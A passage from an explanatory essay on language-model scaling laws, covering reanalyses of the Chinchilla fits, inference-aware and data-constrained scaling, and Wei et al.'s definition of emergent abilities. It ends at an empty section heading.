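Each point in the figure is a training run, with its position giving the compute and model size and its colour giving the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the figure to a vector format, extracted the coordinates and colours with a program, and matched the colours to the scale beside the plot. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. Because the scale has only 256 colours, each loss is accurate to about 0.01. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so they assumed that the centre of each label marks its value. They left out five runs that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, up to 70 percent above those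 of other models with similar compute.

They then repeated Hoffmann's procedure on the remaining 240 runs and got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This fits the recovered data much better than the published formula. Rounding in the published constants explains most of the difference, but the unrounded constants also fit significantly worse. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors, confirmed that the group had averaged the fitting errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the optimiser stopped before finding the best constants.

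The same fault explains why the published range for the exponent a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random samples of the runs. Every refit stopped close to where it had started, so the results hardly varied. When Besiroglu and colleagues let the optimiser finish, the standard error of a was 0.018, and the 80 percent confidence interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so getting an interval as narrow as the published one would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

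The refitted exponents are nearly equal, which makes a = 0.51. For Gopher's budget, the refitted formula gives an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. The corrected Approach 3 therefore supports Chinchilla's design better than the version Hoffmann and colleagues published.

The refit also shrinks Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher. It gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. The difference of 0.026 is less than half the 0.057 that the published constants give. But loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even this difference is large in terms of compute. According to the refitted formula, a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half its compute.

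The agreement with Chinchilla depends heavily on leaving out five runs, as Besiroglu and colleagues did. They report that including the runs gives an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter and leaves a at 0.51. But the constants they list for this fit, which include α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, make a equal to 0.57. These constants give 25.6 tokens per parameter only at around 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and about six at Gopher's budget. An appendix to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* lists several fits to 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10²¹ FLOPs, with similar results. The table shows the optimum each set of constants implies for Gopher's budget.

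| Constants | Exponent a | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.46 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.51 | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 0.57 | 123 billion | 0.78 trillion | 6 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 217 runs | 0.56 to 0.57 | 112 to 124 billion | 0.77 to 0.86 trillion | 6 to 8 |

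There is a case for leaving out the five runs, because nobody would train a large model on so little text per parameter and the formula describes such runs badly. Still, the estimate is imprecise, since five runs out of 245 change it from 18 tokens per parameter to six.

### Ambiguous parameter counts

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed a different problem in the data. Hoffmann and colleagues list the dimensions and parameter count of each of their 50 model designs, but none of the counts matches the one a standard formula gives for those dimensions. The average difference is 7.4 percent and the largest is 15.2 percent. A modified formula, with five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the 50 counts.

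The group used Besiroglu's code to refit the loss formula with each of the three sets of counts. The fitted constants did not differ significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio fell by about 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute with the published counts and by about 0.6 with the standard formula. The discrepancy therefore does not undermine the original result.

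Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the counts on purpose to see how large an error the result could survive:

- Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but not its trend, so equal growth survived.
- Adding a constant to every count, or subtracting one, changed the trend. With constants of up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays at its refitted value, the exponent a then ranges from 0.65 down to 0.43.
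- Stretching or compressing the range of model sizes also changed the trend, because α varied in inverse proportion to the stretching.
- Random errors mainly made the estimates less certain, widening the confidence intervals for the ratio about tenfold at the highest noise levels.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results withstand sizable errors in the parameter counts. That is fair for errors of the size they found in the published counts. Additive errors could change the results more because they affect small models most, and leaving out the embeddings is roughly an additive error. The study shows that the conclusions do not depend on how Hoffmann and colleagues counted parameters, but because it trained no new models, it cannot show whether the conclusions would hold for other models trained on other text.

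### Bias in the IsoFLOP fits

Approach 2, which fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP profile, has become the most popular of Hoffmann's three methods. Its users include Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tests the method on noise-free simulated data, where the right answer is known.

If α and β are equal, the method recovers the optimum exactly. If they differ, the true curve is steeper on one side, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off from the true minimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is right but every predicted size is off by the same factor. With the published Chinchilla constants, the predicted number of tokens is 0.3 percent too low if the tested models range from half to twice the best size, and 5.1 percent too low if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times that size. These errors are small compared with the other uncertainties.

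Experiments that are badly centred on the best model size can do more harm. Researchers have to guess that size before they choose which models to train. If their guesses get worse as budgets grow, the error changes from one budget to the next and distorts the exponent as well. In simulations with very unequal values of α and β, the two effects together made token predictions up to 35 percent too high.

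The study also examined real data from Meta's Llama 3 models. At the budget of the largest model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, Approach 2 gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the loss formula to the same runs. If the direct fit is right, following Approach 2 would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. After the researchers removed off-centre runs and budgets without a clear minimum, the two methods gave nearly the same answer. On the recovered Chinchilla data, the estimated waste was 37.9 percent before this cleaning and 12.5 percent after it. These figures assume that the loss formula is correct. The Chinchilla figures also depend on how the direct fit treats runs with very little text, as the table above suggests.

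### Do model size and training text grow equally?

For text models, most of the evidence puts the exponent for model size between 0.46 and 0.58. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 report as independent confirmation that model size and training data should grow equally. Meta's IsoFLOP runs for Llama 3 gave an exponent of 0.537 for tokens, which leaves 0.463 for parameters. DeepSeek found a value close to Hoffmann's on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and attributed the difference to OpenWebText2's higher quality. Porian and colleagues got only 0.52 on OpenWebText2. They suggest that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, since the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens.

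The remaining disagreement makes a modest difference when extrapolating over a limited range of compute. If compute increases a hundredfold, the best model becomes about 8 times larger with an exponent of 0.46 and about 14 times larger with an exponent of 0.57. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 would make it 29 times larger, but no study that corrected for his group's errors has found a value that high.

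Porian and colleagues mention two theoretical analyses that also derive an exponent of 0.5, although both study simplified learning problems rather than real language models. Equal growth does not hold for all neural networks, however. Porian and colleagues also cite an exponent of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, in experiments on images. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* lists two models, one trained on audio and text and the other on several kinds of data, whose fitted values of α and β imply exponents of about 0.61 and 0.66.

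### Is 20 tokens per parameter the right ratio?

The ratio of tokens to parameters is harder to measure than the exponent, because it depends on the level of the fitted line as well as its slope. Even with the five unusual runs left out, Besiroglu and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more. The ratio may also vary with the training text and the model design. DeepSeek found that the optimal ratio is lower for better text. The MiniCPM team, which developed a family of small language models, found a higher ratio than Hoffmann's and attributed it to improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues doubt that explanation, because their own models included most of the same improvements and still had ratios between 11 and 22.

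An error in the ratio matters less than this range might suggest, because the refitted loss curve is still flat near its minimum. At Gopher's budget, a model half or twice the best size has a loss only about 0.005 higher. Halving or doubling the size changes the ratio by a factor of four, so any ratio between about 5 and 74 wastes at most 16 percent of the compute. Twenty is a sensible default for a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given training budget, but these experiments do not show whether it is better than 15 or 30.

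### Can the formula forecast much larger runs?

A scaling law can be used to choose a good model size and still predict the loss badly. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues refit the Chinchilla law twice, once to 240 runs and once to all 245. For the best model at Gopher's compute budget, the first fit predicts a loss of 1.97 and the second predicts 2.01. This small gap corresponds to a large difference in compute, since according to the first fit, a developer could reach 2.01 with less than a third of Gopher's budget.

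Fits can diverge like this because different combinations of constants describe the same small runs almost equally well. A high irreducible loss E with steep power laws can produce nearly the same curve over the tested range as a low E with shallow ones. At larger budgets, the reducible part of the loss shrinks, so the choice of E matters more. Hoffmann's published E was 1.69, while Besiroglu's fits gave 1.82 and 1.89.

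Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such forecasts can vary. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to each of four sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and Llama 3, in the standard way, starting the optimiser from 3,125 combinations of constants. They then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. Hoffmann's extrapolation of Approach 2 to Gopher's budget went a similar distance beyond its data. Within a single dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

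Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible, so many other sets of constants could fit the data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore developed a search method that guarantees a nearly optimal fit. It divides the possible constants into regions, calculates the lowest error possible in each region, and discards regions that cannot contain the best fit. Better optimisation alone will not always remove the ambiguity, however. In a simulated example with only three constants, forecasts still differed by a factor of 75 among fits whose errors were within 1 percent of the lowest possible.

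These factors compare the most extreme forecasts, and Mlodozeniec and Frei do not estimate how likely each one is. They also fixed the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so their results concern forecasts of the loss, not how to divide compute.

The form of the equation adds further uncertainty. Several recent studies, including *Skaling* (Videau and colleagues, 2026), use a more flexible version of Hoffmann's formula that Mlodozeniec and Frei describe:

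L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

If γ is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. For other values, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. The extra exponent does not change the rule for dividing compute, because minimizing the expression in brackets also minimizes the loss. The best model size still grows as C^(β/(α + β)). However, fitting γ can change the estimates of the other constants, and γ directly affects how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

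Short extrapolations have worked better. Porian and colleagues used their fitted laws to choose the size, learning rate and batch size of a 901-million-parameter model, then trained it with about three times the compute of their largest fitted budget. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. Chinchilla was a much longer extrapolation, but its win over Gopher mainly supports the recommended division of compute, because it would have won even if the loss forecast had been off by several hundredths of a nat.

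## Why are many models trained on far more data than Chinchilla prescribes?

Hoffmann and colleagues' definition of "compute-optimal" counts only training compute. A developer who offers a model to users also pays for every token the model reads or writes, and that cost grows with the number of parameters. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore cost less over its lifetime than a larger one that reaches the same loss with less training compute.

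### Adding the cost of serving

Running a trained model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of the training figure. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add this to the training compute:

total compute = 6ND + 2NS

S is the number of tokens, input and output together, that the model processes for users over its lifetime. Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and look for the N and D that reach it with the least total compute, whereas Hoffmann's group fixed the compute. When S is above zero, the problem has no algebraic solution, so they solve it numerically. They assume that developers can forecast demand before training and that demand doesn't depend on model size.

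In Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula, Chinchilla, for example, has a parameter term of 0.0815 and a data term of 0.0752, for a loss of 1.974. A model with 35 billion parameters has a parameter term of 0.1037, so its data term must fall to 0.0530 to reach the same loss. That takes 3.65 trillion training tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla used, and raises training compute by 30 percent, from 5.88 × 10²³ to 7.66 × 10²³ FLOPs. But the smaller model uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOPs per served token, so it saves as much as the extra 1.78 × 10²³ FLOPs of training after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. That would take seven years at a billion tokens a day, or about eight months at ten billion a day.

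The table adds a model half as large again. All three have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Total FLOPs after 10 trillion served tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |

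Halving the model from 70 billion to 35 billion parameters takes little extra training compute because the loss curve is so flat near its minimum. Halving it again takes four times as much training compute as the 35-billion-parameter model, and the savings from serving the smaller model make up the difference only after about 66 trillion tokens. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the parameter term alone is too large.

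These figures are sensitive to the constants. Hoffmann's unrounded constants put the optimal model size for Chinchilla's budget near 40 billion parameters. With those constants, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 2.6 trillion tokens and would also take less compute to train.

Using Hoffmann's constants, Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens would save 17 percent of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the text, which saves 28 percent. The baseline in these comparisons is above 20 tokens per parameter. The totals for the 13-billion-parameter model imply about 600 billion training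 tokens, or nearly 50 per parameter.

Counting operations also understates the cost of serving a model. A model processes a prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of the hardware idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that processors run at 50 percent of their capacity during training and at 1 percent while generating text. Under these assumptions, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens costs 36 percent more than the cheapest model of equal quality. Measured in operations alone, the best alternative would save barely more than 1 percent.

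### Several attempts per question

The case for small models gets stronger if a developer lets the model try each problem repeatedly. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts. For a fixed serving budget, a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, tested this with 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, most of them from Porian and colleagues' experiments. With equal training compute and serving budgets, small models with very long training beat the compute-optimal ones on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a 37-million-parameter model with 27 attempts predicted the right last word for 49.9 percent of passages, compared with 27.3 percent for the best compute-optimal model,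 which had 455 million parameters and two attempts.

Both scores were below 2 percent on some of the other tasks. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a user only when there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a program's test suite.

### Does more text keep helping?

Most of Hoffmann's runs used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so a model trained on 1,000 or more is far outside the range of data used to fit the formula. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 or more tokens per parameter. The smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss of larger models was still falling at 1,000, the highest ratio tried for them. Average scores on a broad set of tests also improved.

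However, the gains were smaller than the formula predicts. When Sardana and colleagues fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of more text at higher ratios. Even when they fitted it to all 47 runs, it matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model poorly. The real break-even point is therefore probably higher than the 29 trillion tokens in the table above.

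### Ratios in practice

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish the number of training tokens. The Llama and Gemma figures below come from Sardana and colleagues and from Roberts and colleagues, and the Qwen3 figures come from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
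| LLaMA 7B | Meta | 2023 | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Gemma 7B | Google | 2024 | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 2024 | 8 trillion | 889 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion | 4,500 |

Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, about 14 times Chinchilla's ratio. Roberts and colleagues mistakenly describe it as about 290 times the recommended ratio. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, more than Chinchilla, although it has less than an eighth of the parameters.

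The largest models in a family usually stay much closer to 20 tokens per parameter, because developers tend to train every size on similar amounts of text. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model has 29 tokens per parameter. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has about 39, based on its training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in both 6ND and 2N should be the number of active parameters, though the hardware still has to store every parameter. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That is 22 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active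 parameter. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives ratios of about 15 and 480. None of these ratios can be judged against Chinchilla's 20, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from models that use every parameter for every token.

### Training on limited text

Long training needs a lot of text, and there isn't enough for mathematics, rare programming languages and most human languages. Developers then train on the same text for several epochs. Hoffmann's formula doesn't distinguish repeated text from new text, because D is the same whether a model is trained on 100 billion tokens once or 10 billion tokens ten times.

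Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. The first repetition helps almost as much as new text and each later one helps less, so the effective number of tokens cannot exceed U(1 + R*). *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the results of Muennighoff and colleagues, reporting that training for up to about four epochs works almost as well as using fresh text, that useful gains continue to about 16 epochs, and that all gains end at around 40. Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar correction to parameters beyond the optimal number for U tokens, and advised training smaller models for more epochs.

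Under this formula, another epoch never raises the loss, even when it no longer helps. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens and found that the loss rose again with enough epochs. This is overfitting, in which the model fits its training data at the expense of text it hasn't seen. Muennighoff's group had also seen it, but removed most of the affected runs before fitting the formula.

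Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with each repetition and is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The group fitted the law to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs, and got P = 0.023. The next table applies their constants to a 250-million-parameter model with 200 million unique tokens.

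| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Training for sixteen epochs is no better than training for four here, and takes four times the compute. This version of the formula explains 95 percent of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 formula. A version with three more constants explains 99 percent. The penalty also improved the fit to Muennighoff's published runs, which Lovelace and colleagues had not used to develop it.

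They then tested the laws by using each one to work out the best model for three combinations of unique text and compute. They trained these models and measured their perplexity.

| Unique tokens | FLOPs | Chinchilla law | 2023 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 25.31 (280 million parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500 million, 7) | 22.90 (700 million, 5) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.95 (390 million, 8) | 18.65 (550 million, 6) | 18.48 (700 million, 5) |
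| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20.44 (700 million, 10) | 19.34 (950 million, 7) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3) |

With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute made the model worse when either older law determined how to spend it. Following the new law gave better results because the extra compute went into parameters instead of epochs, the opposite of what Muennighoff and colleagues had advised. Lovelace and colleagues trace the conflict to the constants in the 2023 analysis, which came from Hoffmann's runs on C4 and fitted Muennighoff's single-epoch runs poorly. When refitted to Muennighoff's own runs, the 2023 formula also favours larger models.

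The harm from repetition also depends on the training settings. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, which discourages overfitting. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P by about 70 percent. The increase also raised the loss after a single epoch, so stronger weight decay helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best model under strong weight decay had a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 under the usual setting.

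This may explain why a second 2026 study needed no penalty. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the idea of effective tokens but let R* vary with model size and tokens per parameter. They tuned weight decay, trying values up to 1.6. In Lovelace's experiments, the 2023 formula also fitted far better under strong weight decay, explaining 95 percent of the variation. Qin and colleagues found that repeated text is less useful to larger models. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling the model size lowers R* by about a quarter. By their estimate, four epochs is the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and larger models should repeat less.

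They also had a small language model paraphrase the text. This worked better than repetition for small models with little data, but they expect it to be ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Their largest model had 600 million parameters, so their advice for models with 3 or 7 billion is an extrapolation. Lovelace's largest test model had 5 billion, far fewer than the biggest models in use have.

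### What remains of the Chinchilla result

Heavy demand favours small models trained for longer, while scarce text favours larger models than Hoffmann's formula would give. The original finding concerned the lowest loss for a given training budget with unlimited fresh text, so neither effect contradicts it. The penalty in Lovelace's law is zero when R is zero, and the serving term is zero when S is zero. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a different formula that includes the price of data and also gives Chinchilla's optimum when data is free.

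Sardana's runs also support the warning against training on too little text. Models trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter used compute less efficiently. Between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, added compute reduced loss at nearly the same rate.

The newer fits agree less well with equal growth of model size and data. Based on each group's listed constants, the best model size grows as C^0.57 in Sardana's data, C^0.59 in Lovelace's and C^0.61 in Qin's, which gives model size a somewhat larger share of new compute than Hoffmann's estimates did. These groups used smaller models than Hoffmann's, and Lovelace's group trained every size with the same learning rate, which Porian's experiments suggest can distort the exponent. In Lovelace's runs, stronger weight decay alone raised the exponent from 0.59 to 0.64.

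## What did Wei et al. mean by an emergent ability?

The scaling laws discussed so far predict the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Wei and colleagues looked at test scores instead. In their survey, they plotted results from earlier work against training compute and added some analysis of their own, but trained no new models.

### The definition

Wei et al. call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. A model lacks an ability if it does about as well as guessing, and has it if it does substantially better. On a graph of score against scale, the score for an emergent ability stays flat and then rises, and the scale at which the rise begins is the ability's threshold.

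An ability can be absent in small models and still be predictable, although Wei and colleagues imply otherwise by joining the definition and the forecasting claim with the word "thus". Suppose four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 25, 35, 45 and 55 percent on a test with four options per question. The smallest model is at chance and the largest is far above it, yet a straight line through the first three scores predicts the last. Wei's group would not call this ability emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes an online discussion of the paper in which they wrote that many abilities arise smoothly with scale and are not emergent. The definition therefore depends on a flat stretch, where scores stay near chance as models grow, although the one-sentence version leaves this out.

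The unpredictability also applies only to extrapolating from the task scores. These stay flat at smaller scales, so extending the trend would not predict the later rise. Some other measurement, such as the loss on the correct answers, might still change steadily over the same range.

The survey mostly measures scale by training compute. Plots against the number of parameters look similar, because most developers had increased both together. Wei and colleagues did not plot scores against the amount of training text, since many developers train all sizes of a model on the same amount. They warn that no single number captures scale. Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute.

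### Anderson and phase transitions

Machine learning researchers were already using the word "emergence". Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, called it one of the two most important themes in research on large general-purpose models. Wei et al. adapted their general idea of emergence, that quantitative changes in a system can lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour, from Steinhardt's later essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). Wei et al. and Steinhardt both trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson.

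Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists can work out from those laws how large objects behave. One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen atom passes between the hydrogen atoms to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so it stays left-handed or right-handed even though the underlying laws favour neither.

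Anderson's argument is mainly about wholes and their parts, such as a crystal and its atoms. The survey compares small wholes with large ones, since the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is a separate model, not a component of the 175-billion-parameter version. The series of molecules is a closer parallel because it also runs from smaller systems to larger ones. But the inversion rate falls gradually along that series, and handedness does not appear suddenly at any particular size. The essay supports the view that large systems can differ in kind from small ones, but it gives no reason to expect every such difference to appear suddenly.

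The suddenness comes from the comparison with phase transitions, such as the freezing of water. Wei et al. use "phase transition" to mean a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by studying smaller systems. Steinhardt had distinguished the two ideas, using "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in scale and "phase transition" only for sharp ones. His examples of emergence include uranium, where the change is sharp, and specialization, where it is more continuous. Wei et al.'s definition covers only abilities where performance stays flat before rising, so it is closer to what Steinhardt called a phase transition.

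Phase transitions are also defined more exactly in physics. Anderson notes that they become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems. A physicist who simulates a small system therefore sees a rounded curve and has to study how it steepens as the system grows. Nobody has an equivalent theory for language models that predicts how steep a curve of test scores should be.

### Few-shot abilities and their thresholds

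The survey's first examples are few-shot tasks. The table lists some of them, each with the smallest model that scored clearly above chance. The last column, calculated from the survey's list of models, compares that model's training compute with that of the next smaller model in the same family.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs | Compute relative to next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
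| Toxic comment classification | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 5 times |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

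These thresholds are upper limits. The next smaller Chinchilla model has 7.1 billion parameters, so the MMLU score could have started to rise anywhere in the 66-fold range of compute between the two.

Arithmetic is the best-known example. One BIG-Bench task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's scores stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA's stay close to zero until 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. According to the survey's list, the next smaller LaMDA model used as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 (2.3 × 10²² FLOPs) but still scored close to zero, so compute alone does not determine the threshold.

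The threshold also depends on what score counts as having the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies for three-digit addition of 1 percent with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. Eight percent is well above guessing, because a random answer is almost never right, but a reader who requires most answers to be correct would put the threshold at 175 billion. The survey does not define "well above random" with a number.

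On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less average no better than guessing across the 57 subjects. The largest GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models score far above chance. They have between 70 billion and 280 billion parameters, but their training compute differs by less than a factor of two. From the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher and Chinchilla models to the largest ones, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. Wei and colleagues suggest that answering knowledge questions across so many subjects might require a model above this threshold, at least if it cannot look anything up.

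TruthfulQA tests whether models answer truthfully when people commonly believe something false. Its creators chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and no size of GPT-3 does better than chance. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Gopher stays at chance up to 7.1 billion parameters, but its 280-billion-parameter version scores more than 20 percent above chance. GPT-3's flat line is weaker evidence than the others because the choice of questions helps to explain it.

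Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50 percent. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models do no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a similarly large model that reads text in both directions. But the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored above chance even though it also generates text from left to right. Failure at one scale is therefore poor evidence that a type of model can never do a task. Still, a larger model may also fail. On dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were at chance.

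The survey also sorts the 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores change with scale. Some rise smoothly, some jump, some stay flat for every model, and 40 fit none of these descriptions, for example because the results are too noisy. Two members of the group labelled the emergent tasks by hand and acknowledged that "near-random" is open to interpretation. They found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent, though those involving analogies, ambiguous words, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotions were the most likely to be. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks were relatively unlikely to be emergent, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

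### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it has no effect on performance, or harms it, until the model is large enough. They test this by comparing the same model with and without the technique, not by comparing its performance with chance.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include the intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. Among LaMDA models, this method beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only for those with at least 68 billion parameters, trained with about 10²³ FLOPs. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, it began to beat ordinary prompting for PaLM at 62 billion parameters. Instruction tuning, or further training on tasks phrased as instructions, worsened performance on unfamiliar tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved it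 for those with 68 billion.

Some techniques start to help at much smaller scales. With a "scratchpad", a model is trained further to write down intermediate results. This improved eight-digit addition in LaMDA models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Emergence on Word in Context required almost 30,000 times as much compute. So emergence in the survey's sense is not confined to the largest models of the day.

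The rule for techniques is looser than the one for tasks. Suppose a technique changes the score by −4, −1, +2 and +5 points in four models of increasing size. The effect improves by 3 points each time, so the first two results are enough to predict the other two. The technique still counts as emergent under the survey's rule, because it hurts models below a certain scale and helps those above it. Evidence that chain-of-thought prompting helps only large models is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change.

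### The survey's own qualifications

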